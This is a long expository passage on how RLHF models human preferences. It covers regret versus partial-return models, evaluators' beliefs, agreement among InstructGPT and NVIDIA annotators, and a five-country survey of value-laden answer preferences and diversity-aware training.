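Here σ is the clip, Σr is its partial return, and V* is the most reward the learner could still collect from a given situation. At best, the van could have finished with a total of −4. After clip A, that total is still possible, so the clip's regret is 0. After clip B, the best possible total is −8, so its regret is 4. For a difference in regret of 4, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose A about 98 per cent of the time.

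Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain ratings of the virtual dog, but it is measured against the best possible behaviour rather than the learner's current behaviour. A clip's regret therefore stays the same as the learner improves, so an evaluator who judges by regret has a fixed standard.

The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

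### What unlimited comparisons could determine

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, every reward function that best fits the data leads to the same optimal policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable.

1. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function must predict the correct probabilities for every pair, so it ranks all clips by regret in the same order as the true reward function.
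2. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. The clips that share first place in the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. The data include every action in every situation. The top clips therefore show which actions are optimal in each situation, and these actions determine the optimal policies.

They also proved that the partial-return model can fail. In one case, adding a constant to every reward leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, even though it can change which policy is best when the policy can decide how long a task lasts. For example, the model predicts the same choices between clips of equal length whether the van's reward is −1 or +1 per step. But with −1 the van should hurry to its destination, and with +1 it should avoid arriving so that it can collect reward forever.

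In another failure, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. An evaluator who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the learner can't tell from her choices whether to gamble. Occasional errors would help, because under the Bradley-Terry model their frequency shows how far apart the rewards are.

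These results describe what researchers could learn if people followed each model exactly. Whether people do is a separate question.

### Which model fits people's choices

To test this, Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a grid. They taught participants the rewards as amounts of money, such as $50 for reaching the destination, then asked them which of two short routes they preferred. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained.

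On judgements held back for testing, the partial-return model had an average loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50/50. This means the partial-return model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 54 per cent, and the regret model about 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that participants could answer "same", which neither model can predict with confidence. The game also made the best route hard to work out, so even someone who wanted to judge by regret would have made mistakes.

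The difference mattered more when the researchers used the judgements to learn a reward. With about 180 or more judgements, both models led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

Most training of chat assistants treats a whole answer as a single step, so the choice between these models makes little difference. It matters more for tasks with many steps, where an evaluator may see only part of the work and has to guess how it will turn out.

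### Evaluators' beliefs about the agent

The regret model assumes that the learner will behave perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead judge by what they believe the learner can do. Their model replaces the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the evaluator imagines the learner following.

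They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −10 if it falls, while the long road is worth 4. An evaluator who expects a 10 per cent chance of a fall values the short road at 8 and prefers it. One who expects a 50 per cent chance values it at 0 and prefers the long road. The two evaluators prefer different roads even though they value each outcome the same.

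Comparisons therefore do not cancel out every expectation, since doubts about a car's driving count more heavily against the cliff road.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car drive safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. After checks on attention and data quality, the researchers analysed 46 people per group. For each person, they averaged only the answers the person had marked as extremely confident.

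People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed detectably from the group that saw no video.

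The researchers attribute this to people's beliefs about the car. People who had seen the crash did describe the car's abilities more negatively in their written comments, as rated by GPT-4. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety in general, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

Evaluators' mistaken beliefs about how an agent moves can lead to a worse policy. Dandekar and colleagues trained simulated agents on a grid with a goal and two cliffs, using simulated evaluators. When the agent made no random moves, the average return was 7.92 with evaluators who correctly assumed this and 3.47 with evaluators who assumed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with evaluators who correctly assumed this and −8.45 with evaluators who assumed it never moved at random. With 10 per cent random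 moves, however, evaluators who assumed there were none did better than those who knew the true rate, with 3.11 against 1.47.

### Teaching people to fit the model

If a preference model describes people badly, researchers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026). They reused the delivery game and taught everyone its rewards, so the goal stayed the same while they changed how people judged the routes.

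In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with corrections. In a variant, they then moved people to a new game set in space, with different rewards. In another experiment, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, which one reflected "better decision-making".

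The table shows how often an error-free version of each model predicted people's choices.

| Intervention | People per group | Model | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach it, then change the game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
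| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people a quantity or teaching it to them had a large effect on their choices in the same game. Asking a new question moved their choices about 10 points towards partial return but had no detectable effect for regret. Regret already predicted choices better than partial return did in each control group. This agrees with the earlier study and left less room to improve regret's predictions.

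The results for teaching need careful interpretation because the researchers also changed the question to match the lesson. They asked people trained in partial return which path had the highest "score so far", which people can calculate correctly without preferring that path. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, participants taught partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for those taught regret.

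The later experiments were also small, and the researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly for failing to understand the task or pay attention. Their significance tests treated each judgement as a separate data point, although each person gave about 50, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

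People taught partial return followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems described above. Teaching people this way would also be harder when training a chat assistant, because developers have no known reward from which to calculate the right answers.

### Goals and errors

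The researchers who ran the delivery experiments knew what participants were trying to achieve, so they could recognise a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observers cannot recognise mistakes from behaviour alone. Observers see only a person's actions, which the paper describes as the product of a reward function, representing her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes.

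Suppose an evaluator always chooses a clip of a robot doing a backflip over a clip of it falling. At least three pairs fit her choices.

| Her goal | How she chooses | What she chooses | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflips | Picks what she wants | Backflips | Backflip |
| Falls | Picks the opposite of what she wants | Backflips | Fall |
| None | Picks backflips out of habit | Backflips | Anything |

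More comparisons would not distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second explanation is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the way of choosing. The third is also short, because it just lists what the person does. A realistic account takes longer to describe because it has to separate her goals from her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so choosing the simplest explanation can give the wrong answer. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because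 a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Few people would take the second explanation seriously, but the driving study offers a more realistic case. An evaluator who prefers the slower car may care a lot about safety, or she may underestimate how well the car drives. If she underestimates it, the faster route might serve her better, but her choices alone do not show which explanation is correct.

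Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning people's goals requires assumptions that observation cannot supply, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. One reply is that fairly modest assumptions may be enough. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, which already excludes the evaluator who wants falls. With that assumption and a 10 per cent error rate, Christiano and colleagues trained policies that did well on several games whose scores the learner never received.

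Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) go further in *Human irrationality*, arguing that a person's systematic errors can reveal extra information about her goals if researchers model the errors correctly. In the gamble above, a simple case, the frequency of errors could reveal whether the prize was 9 or 11. They also find that wrongly assuming a person is rational can be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

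Their result depends on having the right model of people's errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers cannot infer from behaviour alone. Researchers can estimate such a model on tasks where they know the goal, as in the delivery game. To apply it to a question about telling a flatmate that one is moving out, they would have to assume that people make the same kinds of errors in both cases.

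## InstructGPT: testing a reward model on new evaluators

In the delivery and Atari experiments, the researchers told evaluators what the goal was. People ask a chat assistant for many things with no agreed goal, so each evaluator might apply her own standard. OpenAI ran an early test of this possibility while training InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a reward model fitted to some evaluators' judgements could predict the judgements of others with only a small loss of accuracy.

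### Choosing and instructing the evaluators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Candidates first took a four-part screening test.

1. They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
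3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, though they made the final choice subjectively. A candidate who ranked answers by a very different standard from theirs was therefore less likely to be hired.

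Contractors then received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. For each prompt, an evaluator ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. To save money, the researchers had only one evaluator judge most comparisons, so they could not use most of the training data to check whether two people would disagree about a pair.

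### Predicting evaluators left out of training

When evaluators judged the same answers, those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened by a test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening was apparently not necessary for this level of agreement, though the second group may have judged easier pairs.

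Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With p_e at 50 per cent, the two groups' rates give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. If ties counted as a third answer, chance agreement could be lower and kappa higher.

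For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their evaluators into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by evaluators in their training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by evaluators who were left out. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for the evaluators who were left out.

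Evaluators disagree too often for any single score to predict all their choices, which limits how far accuracy could rise above 72.4 per cent. The best possible model would always pick the more popular answer. If every pair split evaluators 84 to 16, two evaluators would agree about 73 per cent of the time, and this model would be right 84 per cent of the time. If evaluators were instead unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree about as often, but the model would be right only 73 per cent of the time. These are the two extremes, so if the agreement rate also holds for the pairs in this test, the best possible accuracy is between 73 and 84 per cent.

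### What a small drop can hide

The result is good evidence against evaluators having unrelated standards, since accuracy for new people would then have fallen to about 50 per cent. It also shows that the reward model learned more than the habits of particular individuals. In a separate check, the evaluators who took no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original evaluators did. That check is easier to pass, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people with quite different tastes can agree that this is bad.

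But a reward model can predict new evaluators' choices as accurately as those of the evaluators it was trained on and still miss a lasting disagreement. Suppose each of the five groups has eight people, of whom six always prefer the shorter answer and two always prefer the warmer one. A model trained on four groups learns to favour the shorter answer. It correctly predicts 75 per cent of choices both in those groups and in the fifth, but it is always wrong about the two people in each group who prefer the warmer answer. As with the earlier 60/40 split, random mistakes could produce the same figures.

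The drop measures how much the new group as a whole differs from the earlier ones. Five groups drawn from one team are likely to be similar, especially when the team's members share an employer, instructions and a chat room. National samples are a harder test because they allow comparisons between people who had no common training. Researchers also need to know how often evaluators disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices after three days and picked the same side 68 per cent of the time.

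Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method had aligned the model with a specific group of people, and that the mostly English-speaking contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target. They suggested that evaluators from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group.

### Agreement in later datasets

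Later datasets report higher agreement, but for different tasks and often after heavy filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had about 1,000 evaluators rate the helpfulness of single answers from 0 to 4. In its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had more than 6,400 evaluators from 77 countries and regions say which of two answers was better and by how much. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 preference judgements. Evaluators in *PairPref* (2026) answered the much narrower question of whether a user's known preference applied to a new situation.

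| Dataset | Stage or group | Agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened evaluators | 72.6% | 50% |
| InstructGPT | Evaluators without screening | 77.3% | 50% |
| HelpSteer2 | First collection | κ = 0.465 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | After better guidelines and quality control | κ = 0.706 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Final dataset | κ = 0.791 | 0 |
| *TaP* | 300 samples | Nearly 80% | 50% |
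| HelpSteer3-Preference | Final dataset | κ = 0.890 | 0 |
| *PairPref* | 400 situations | 99.25% (κ = 0.985) | 50% (κ = 0) |

The 50 per cent levels assume a choice between two options with no ties. The NVIDIA figures use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

NVIDIA's figures rose partly because the researchers removed disagreement. For *HelpSteer2*, they clarified the guidelines, dropped evaluators who often disagreed with others, and collected up to five ratings per answer but kept only the three closest together. They then discarded prompts on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In all, they excluded about half of the ratings from the final dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some differences come from individual preferences rather than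 misunderstanding the task.

This kind of filtering can produce agreement even among people who choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between answers A and B, at least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three who agree most would always produce unanimous agreement. NVIDIA's finer scales and smaller panels weaken this effect, but the kappa of 0.890 still describes only the judgements left after filtering, and evaluators in general may agree much less.

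A high percentage of agreement can also mean little when one answer is very common. In another check in *PairPref*, one evaluator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, but this is the rate expected by chance given how often each accepted items, so kappa was 0.

Some of the removed disagreement probably reflects different standards. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several of the NVIDIA researchers, sorted disagreements in preference datasets by cause. They traced most of them to factors such as unclear requests or the style of the answer, and concluded that simple noise was a poor explanation. They also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models failed to account for these disagreements.

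Recent reward models still predict ordinary preferences imperfectly. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary model picked the response people preferred in 74.2 per cent of general pairs and 87.5 per cent of mathematics pairs, compared with 59.6 and 70.8 per cent for a public model. These tests excluded ties and used different data from InstructGPT's, so they do not measure progress since 2022. Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for most current assistants. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

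### Three accounts of what evaluators are for

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what developers want from evaluators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. The earlier 60/40 split between a short message to a flatmate and longer advice about telling her in person means something different under each role.

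Under extension, evaluators are meant to answer as the designers would if they had the time. If the designers prefer the short message, the 40 evaluators who chose the longer answer made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them. The natural check is to compare the evaluators' judgements with the designers' own on the same examples.

When judgments are used as evidence, evaluators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether the law requires a month's notice. If evaluators split 60/40 on that, some of them are wrong, and expertise or a larger majority would help to show who. The designers may instead want to know what a community thinks, such as whether people find it rude to give notice by text. Then the 60/40 split is the finding, and recording only the majority's answer would lose part of it.

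If evaluators have authority, they have a right to settle the question because of who they are. Coyne argues that they could acquire this right if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agreed to be bound by their decisions. The 40 evaluators would then have been outvoted without being mistaken, and the developers would have to show that the voting rule was fair. A low rate of agreement would not count against the evaluators.

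Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers selected evaluators who agreed with them and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". On this reading, agreement among evaluators and the reward model's accurate predictions for new evaluators are sensible checks on how well OpenAI had taught its standard. They are weak evidence about what the evaluators would have preferred without that teaching, and even weaker evidence about the public's preferences.

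He also criticises OpenAI for mixing the roles. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise makes sense if they are supplying evidence that the researchers lack. But the instructions, which told evaluators to look for harmless answers, did not make clear whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, their own or their community's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement in this field, which is plausible, but he does not test it. *HelpSteer2* does not isolate the effect of clearer guidelines either, because its quality control improved at the same time.

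He proposes collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. Designers could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could check facts, and a representative sample could decide how an assistant handles political controversy. Training would still have to weigh these judgements against each other, and he leaves open who should choose the weights.

### Written principles as a supplied standard

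If developers write the standard down, evaluators only need to understand it in the same way, even if they did not share it beforehand. For example, the instructions might say that when a user wants to tell someone something, a message she can send is better than general advice. An evaluator who would personally prefer the longer advice can still see that the rule favours the short message.

OpenAI changed the standard it gave evaluators during the project. It told them to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. An evaluator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders even if her own values hadn't changed.

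Some evidence suggests that evaluators absorb such guidance. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's evaluators explained their choices in writing, and a language model sorted the explanations. About 90 per cent mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, and only 5.9 per cent mentioned style. But people may not know or admit everything that influences them, so this is better evidence that they understood the guidelines than that style had no effect on their choices.

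A policy can also learn faults in the instructions given to evaluators. OpenAI told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, relies more heavily on written principles. Developers write the principles, and a language model judges which answer follows them better. Coyne describes the result as a mixture, because the choice of principles extends the designers' judgement, while the model applies words such as "harmful" using what it has learned from human writing. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a body chosen to represent the public selects the principles, which gives people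 outside the company some authority over the standard.

People can still disagree about which principles to adopt, how to rank them and what they mean in a hard case. OpenAI's instructions ended by telling evaluators to use their best judgement. High agreement under a written rule also doesn't show what evaluators personally prefer. If 95 of 100 evaluators choose the short message because the instructions favour messages that are ready to send, the developers learn that the rule is clear, but not how many of the 100 would have preferred the longer answer.

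## The five-country survey: how far preferences for answers differ

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT evaluators a shared standard. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick the answer they preferred. Choices varied widely within every country, while 21 language models mostly wrote answers that expressed similar values. The researchers, most of them at Meta, concluded that ordinary preference data can hide disagreement. Evaluators cannot show that their values differ if all the answers they choose from express similar values.

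### Four answers to each prompt

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it by race. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?"

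Each prompt came with four answers of two or three sentences, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and translated by professionals. One was the model's ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model to write from different perspectives on a scale of values, then selected one answer from each end of the scale and one balanced answer.

For 70 per cent of the prompts, the researchers used one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

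- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason and individual choice.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise tolerance, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

For example, if a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, a model might give a traditional answer, wishing her strength from her faith, or a secular one, telling her that healing takes time.

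A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a scale was the average of these values across their choices. Someone who always picked the balanced answer would score 0.5, as would someone who picked each extreme half the time.

### People and models on the same scales

In all five countries, the scores had a single peak near 0.5 and spread widely on both sides. Many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked much alike, although the same two scales separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest the similarity arose because their prompts were everyday and non-political. For requests like these, the results give little support to the idea that evaluators form distinct groups by nationality.

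The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both.

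The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, a small Llama model's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. These models date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced most of them, so the 41 per cent figure does not describe current assistants.

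### How much of the spread could be chance

The wide spread of scores does not by itself show lasting differences between people, because each person's scores rested on few choices. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts used the two scales, so an American's scores rested on five or six choices on average, about three per scale.

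If everyone picked at random among the three remaining answers, making three such choices per scale, 26 per cent of people would score exactly 0.5 on each scale, 37 per cent would score higher and 37 per cent lower. The scores would have a single peak at the balanced answer, with some people in every combination of values, even though nobody had a different standard from anyone else. About 40 per cent of people would score 0.5 or more on both scales (0.63 × 0.63). If the lowest model scores were near 0.5, random choice would therefore produce almost the same figure as the reported 41 per cent.

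The similarity may be a coincidence, but it means we cannot treat the 41 per cent as the share of people whose values match the models'. Each model's score also averaged its answers to all the prompts on a scale, so chance would make the models look more alike than the people. A better test would be whether people who pick the traditional answer to one prompt tend to pick it for others, but the paper does not report one.

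The average is more informative than the spread. When people did not choose the ordinary answer, they chose traditional answers about as often as secular-rational ones, and survival answers about as often as self-expression ones. People did want answers that the models seldom wrote, whether a consistent minority chose them or most people chose them some of the time.

The ordinary answer was also popular, especially in the United States. It usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side, so participants often had two answers to choose from on that side. Including these choices shifted the scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. Many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

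### Why similar answers hide different standards

Suppose two evaluators agree about everything except religion. One adds 2 to the score of a religious answer and the other subtracts 2. If they compare two secular answers, religion affects neither score, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices from both evaluators. Developers could collect a million such comparisons without learning that the evaluators differ. If one answer is religious and the two are otherwise equally good, the first evaluator picks the religious answer 88 per cent of the time and the second picks it 12 per cent of the time.

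Developers usually produce candidate answers by temperature sampling, in which the model writes each answer separately, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often a set of four such answers to a survey prompt included at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15 per cent of sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values.

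If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, 15 per cent would mean that about 4 per cent of single answers were traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Developers would then need about 23 separate answers per prompt to raise the figure to 60 per cent. More randomness did not reliably help, since it can change an answer's wording without changing the values expressed.

The researchers proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by instructing the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The instruction did not name any values.

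| Value expressed by at least one of four answers | Answers written separately | Answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

When GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested that the user might need a break or some company, and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

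The models could evidently write a wider range of answers than they did by default. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims more broadly that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the evidence for this, partly because the earlier paper had no human baseline and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. The critique does not settle whether the broader claim is true, but it finds that prompting reliably increases diversity.

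### Training with narrow and varied answers

To find out whether a narrow range of candidate answers also limits training, the researchers used PRISM, the most diverse open preference dataset they knew of. Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) built it from 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants included census-representative samples from the UK and the US. They talked about controversial or value-laden subjects and received no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Each rating is linked to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study individuals as well as averages. If training on PRISM fails to pick up a difference in values, a narrow choice of people or subjects is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

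Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept PRISM's opening prompts and compared three sets of candidate answers. One contained answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote separately, another contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers that Llama wrote together. To simulate an evaluator who always wanted a given value, they had GPT-4o choose the answer that best expressed it, rather than using the participants' own choices.

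They then tested four ways of teaching a model this preference.

- Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen answers as examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate the chosen answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make chosen answers more probable than rejected ones, without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. Here the reward came from GPT-4o's comparisons of the model's new answers with answers in the dataset.

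The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each figure shows how often GPT-4o rated the adapted model's answer as expressing the target value better than the original model's answer, so 50 per cent means no change.

| Target value | Method | Separate answers, one model | Separate answers, 21 models | Answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
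| | SFT | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| | SFT | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| | SFT, then DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

For all three methods that changed the model's parameters, answers written together by one model worked much better than separate answers from 21 models. The paper describes the improvement as across the board, but prompt steering towards survival values did worse with the answers written together. Training on the original PRISM answers still helped, raising the figure for survival values to between 61 and 65 per cent. With answers written together, the three training methods reached between 55 and 96 per cent across both model sizes and all four values. The gains were smallest for secular-rational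 values, which the original models already tended to express.

The results depend on GPT-4o as an automated judge. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 85.8 per cent of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 78.3 per cent of the time about survival and self-expression. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows how well a model learned GPT-4o's preferences from each dataset. The comparison between the three sets of candidate answers is fair because GPT-4o judged them all, but real evaluators would be less consistent.

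Some models trained on the varied answers began their own answers with phrases such as "From a scientific perspective". The judge may also have rewarded these labels, which could make an answer seem more secular-rational without changing much of its content.

In the survey, a similar judge was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and scale. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards 0.5, so they cannot explain why the scores fell on one side of it, although a consistent bias could. The researchers measured this accuracy on the short answers shown to participants, but the models could write much longer ones.

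### How often ordinary answers divide people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues designed the survey to bring out differences. In an earlier study with about 200 people per country, they found that the two Inglehart-Welzel scales separated people's preferences particularly well, so they used these scales for most of the main survey. For each prompt, they also looked for answers that were clearly distinct but equally plausible. This design is a good way to find out whether differences exist, but it does not show how often people would disagree about the answers an assistant normally gives.

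The survey's results set a minimum for how often two people from the same country would choose the same answer in the survey. If 61 per cent of American choices went to the ordinary answer, two randomly chosen Americans would pick the same one of the four at least 42 per cent of the time (0.61² + 0.39²/3). For Indians, the minimum is 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if everyone chose at random. The real figures could be much higher, because any prompt with a clear favourite would raise them.

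Two people in the five-country survey could also have chosen different answers and still been content with the same one. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a small study, 20 participants could accept as many answers to a prompt as they liked. On average, individuals accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 answers per prompt, and at least 71 per cent of the answers each person accepted were ones that two or more of a group of three had accepted.

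Community Alignment, the dataset that followed the survey, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid evaluators in the same five countries, collected in two waves during 2025. Evaluators were instructed to rely only on their own opinions. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

Even if it did, the figure would not describe ordinary use, because in the first turn of each conversation three of the four answers were written together to express diverse values, and only the fourth was an ordinary answer. The evaluators were also less representative than the survey participants. They had to know some English, many were highly educated, and people over 55 often struggled with the software. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

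Answers that differ in values may still be alike in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used Community Alignment to study whether people prefer answers that agree with them. In the English data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7 per cent. The two answers were equally agreeable in the other 67.8 per cent, so most of the choices could not reveal a preference for or against agreement, and the near-even split is only weak evidence that people are indifferent to it.

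Many everyday disagreements about answers may have little to do with cultural values. In the datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied for *Diverging Preferences*, people often disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to organise it and whether the model should have refused. The five-country survey could reveal little about preferences for length because all its answers were two or three sentences long.

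Preferences also differ between groups when people vote on ordinary model answers, which researchers have not written to bring out those differences. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in the UK and the US, sampled by age, ethnicity, location and political affiliation, compared 28 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups of votes on the comparison site LMArena often favour opposite models. But group preferences between whole models do not show how often two people would disagree about a particular answer. To measure that, researchers could give the same ordinary answers to ten or more people and ask each person which is best and which others are also acceptable.

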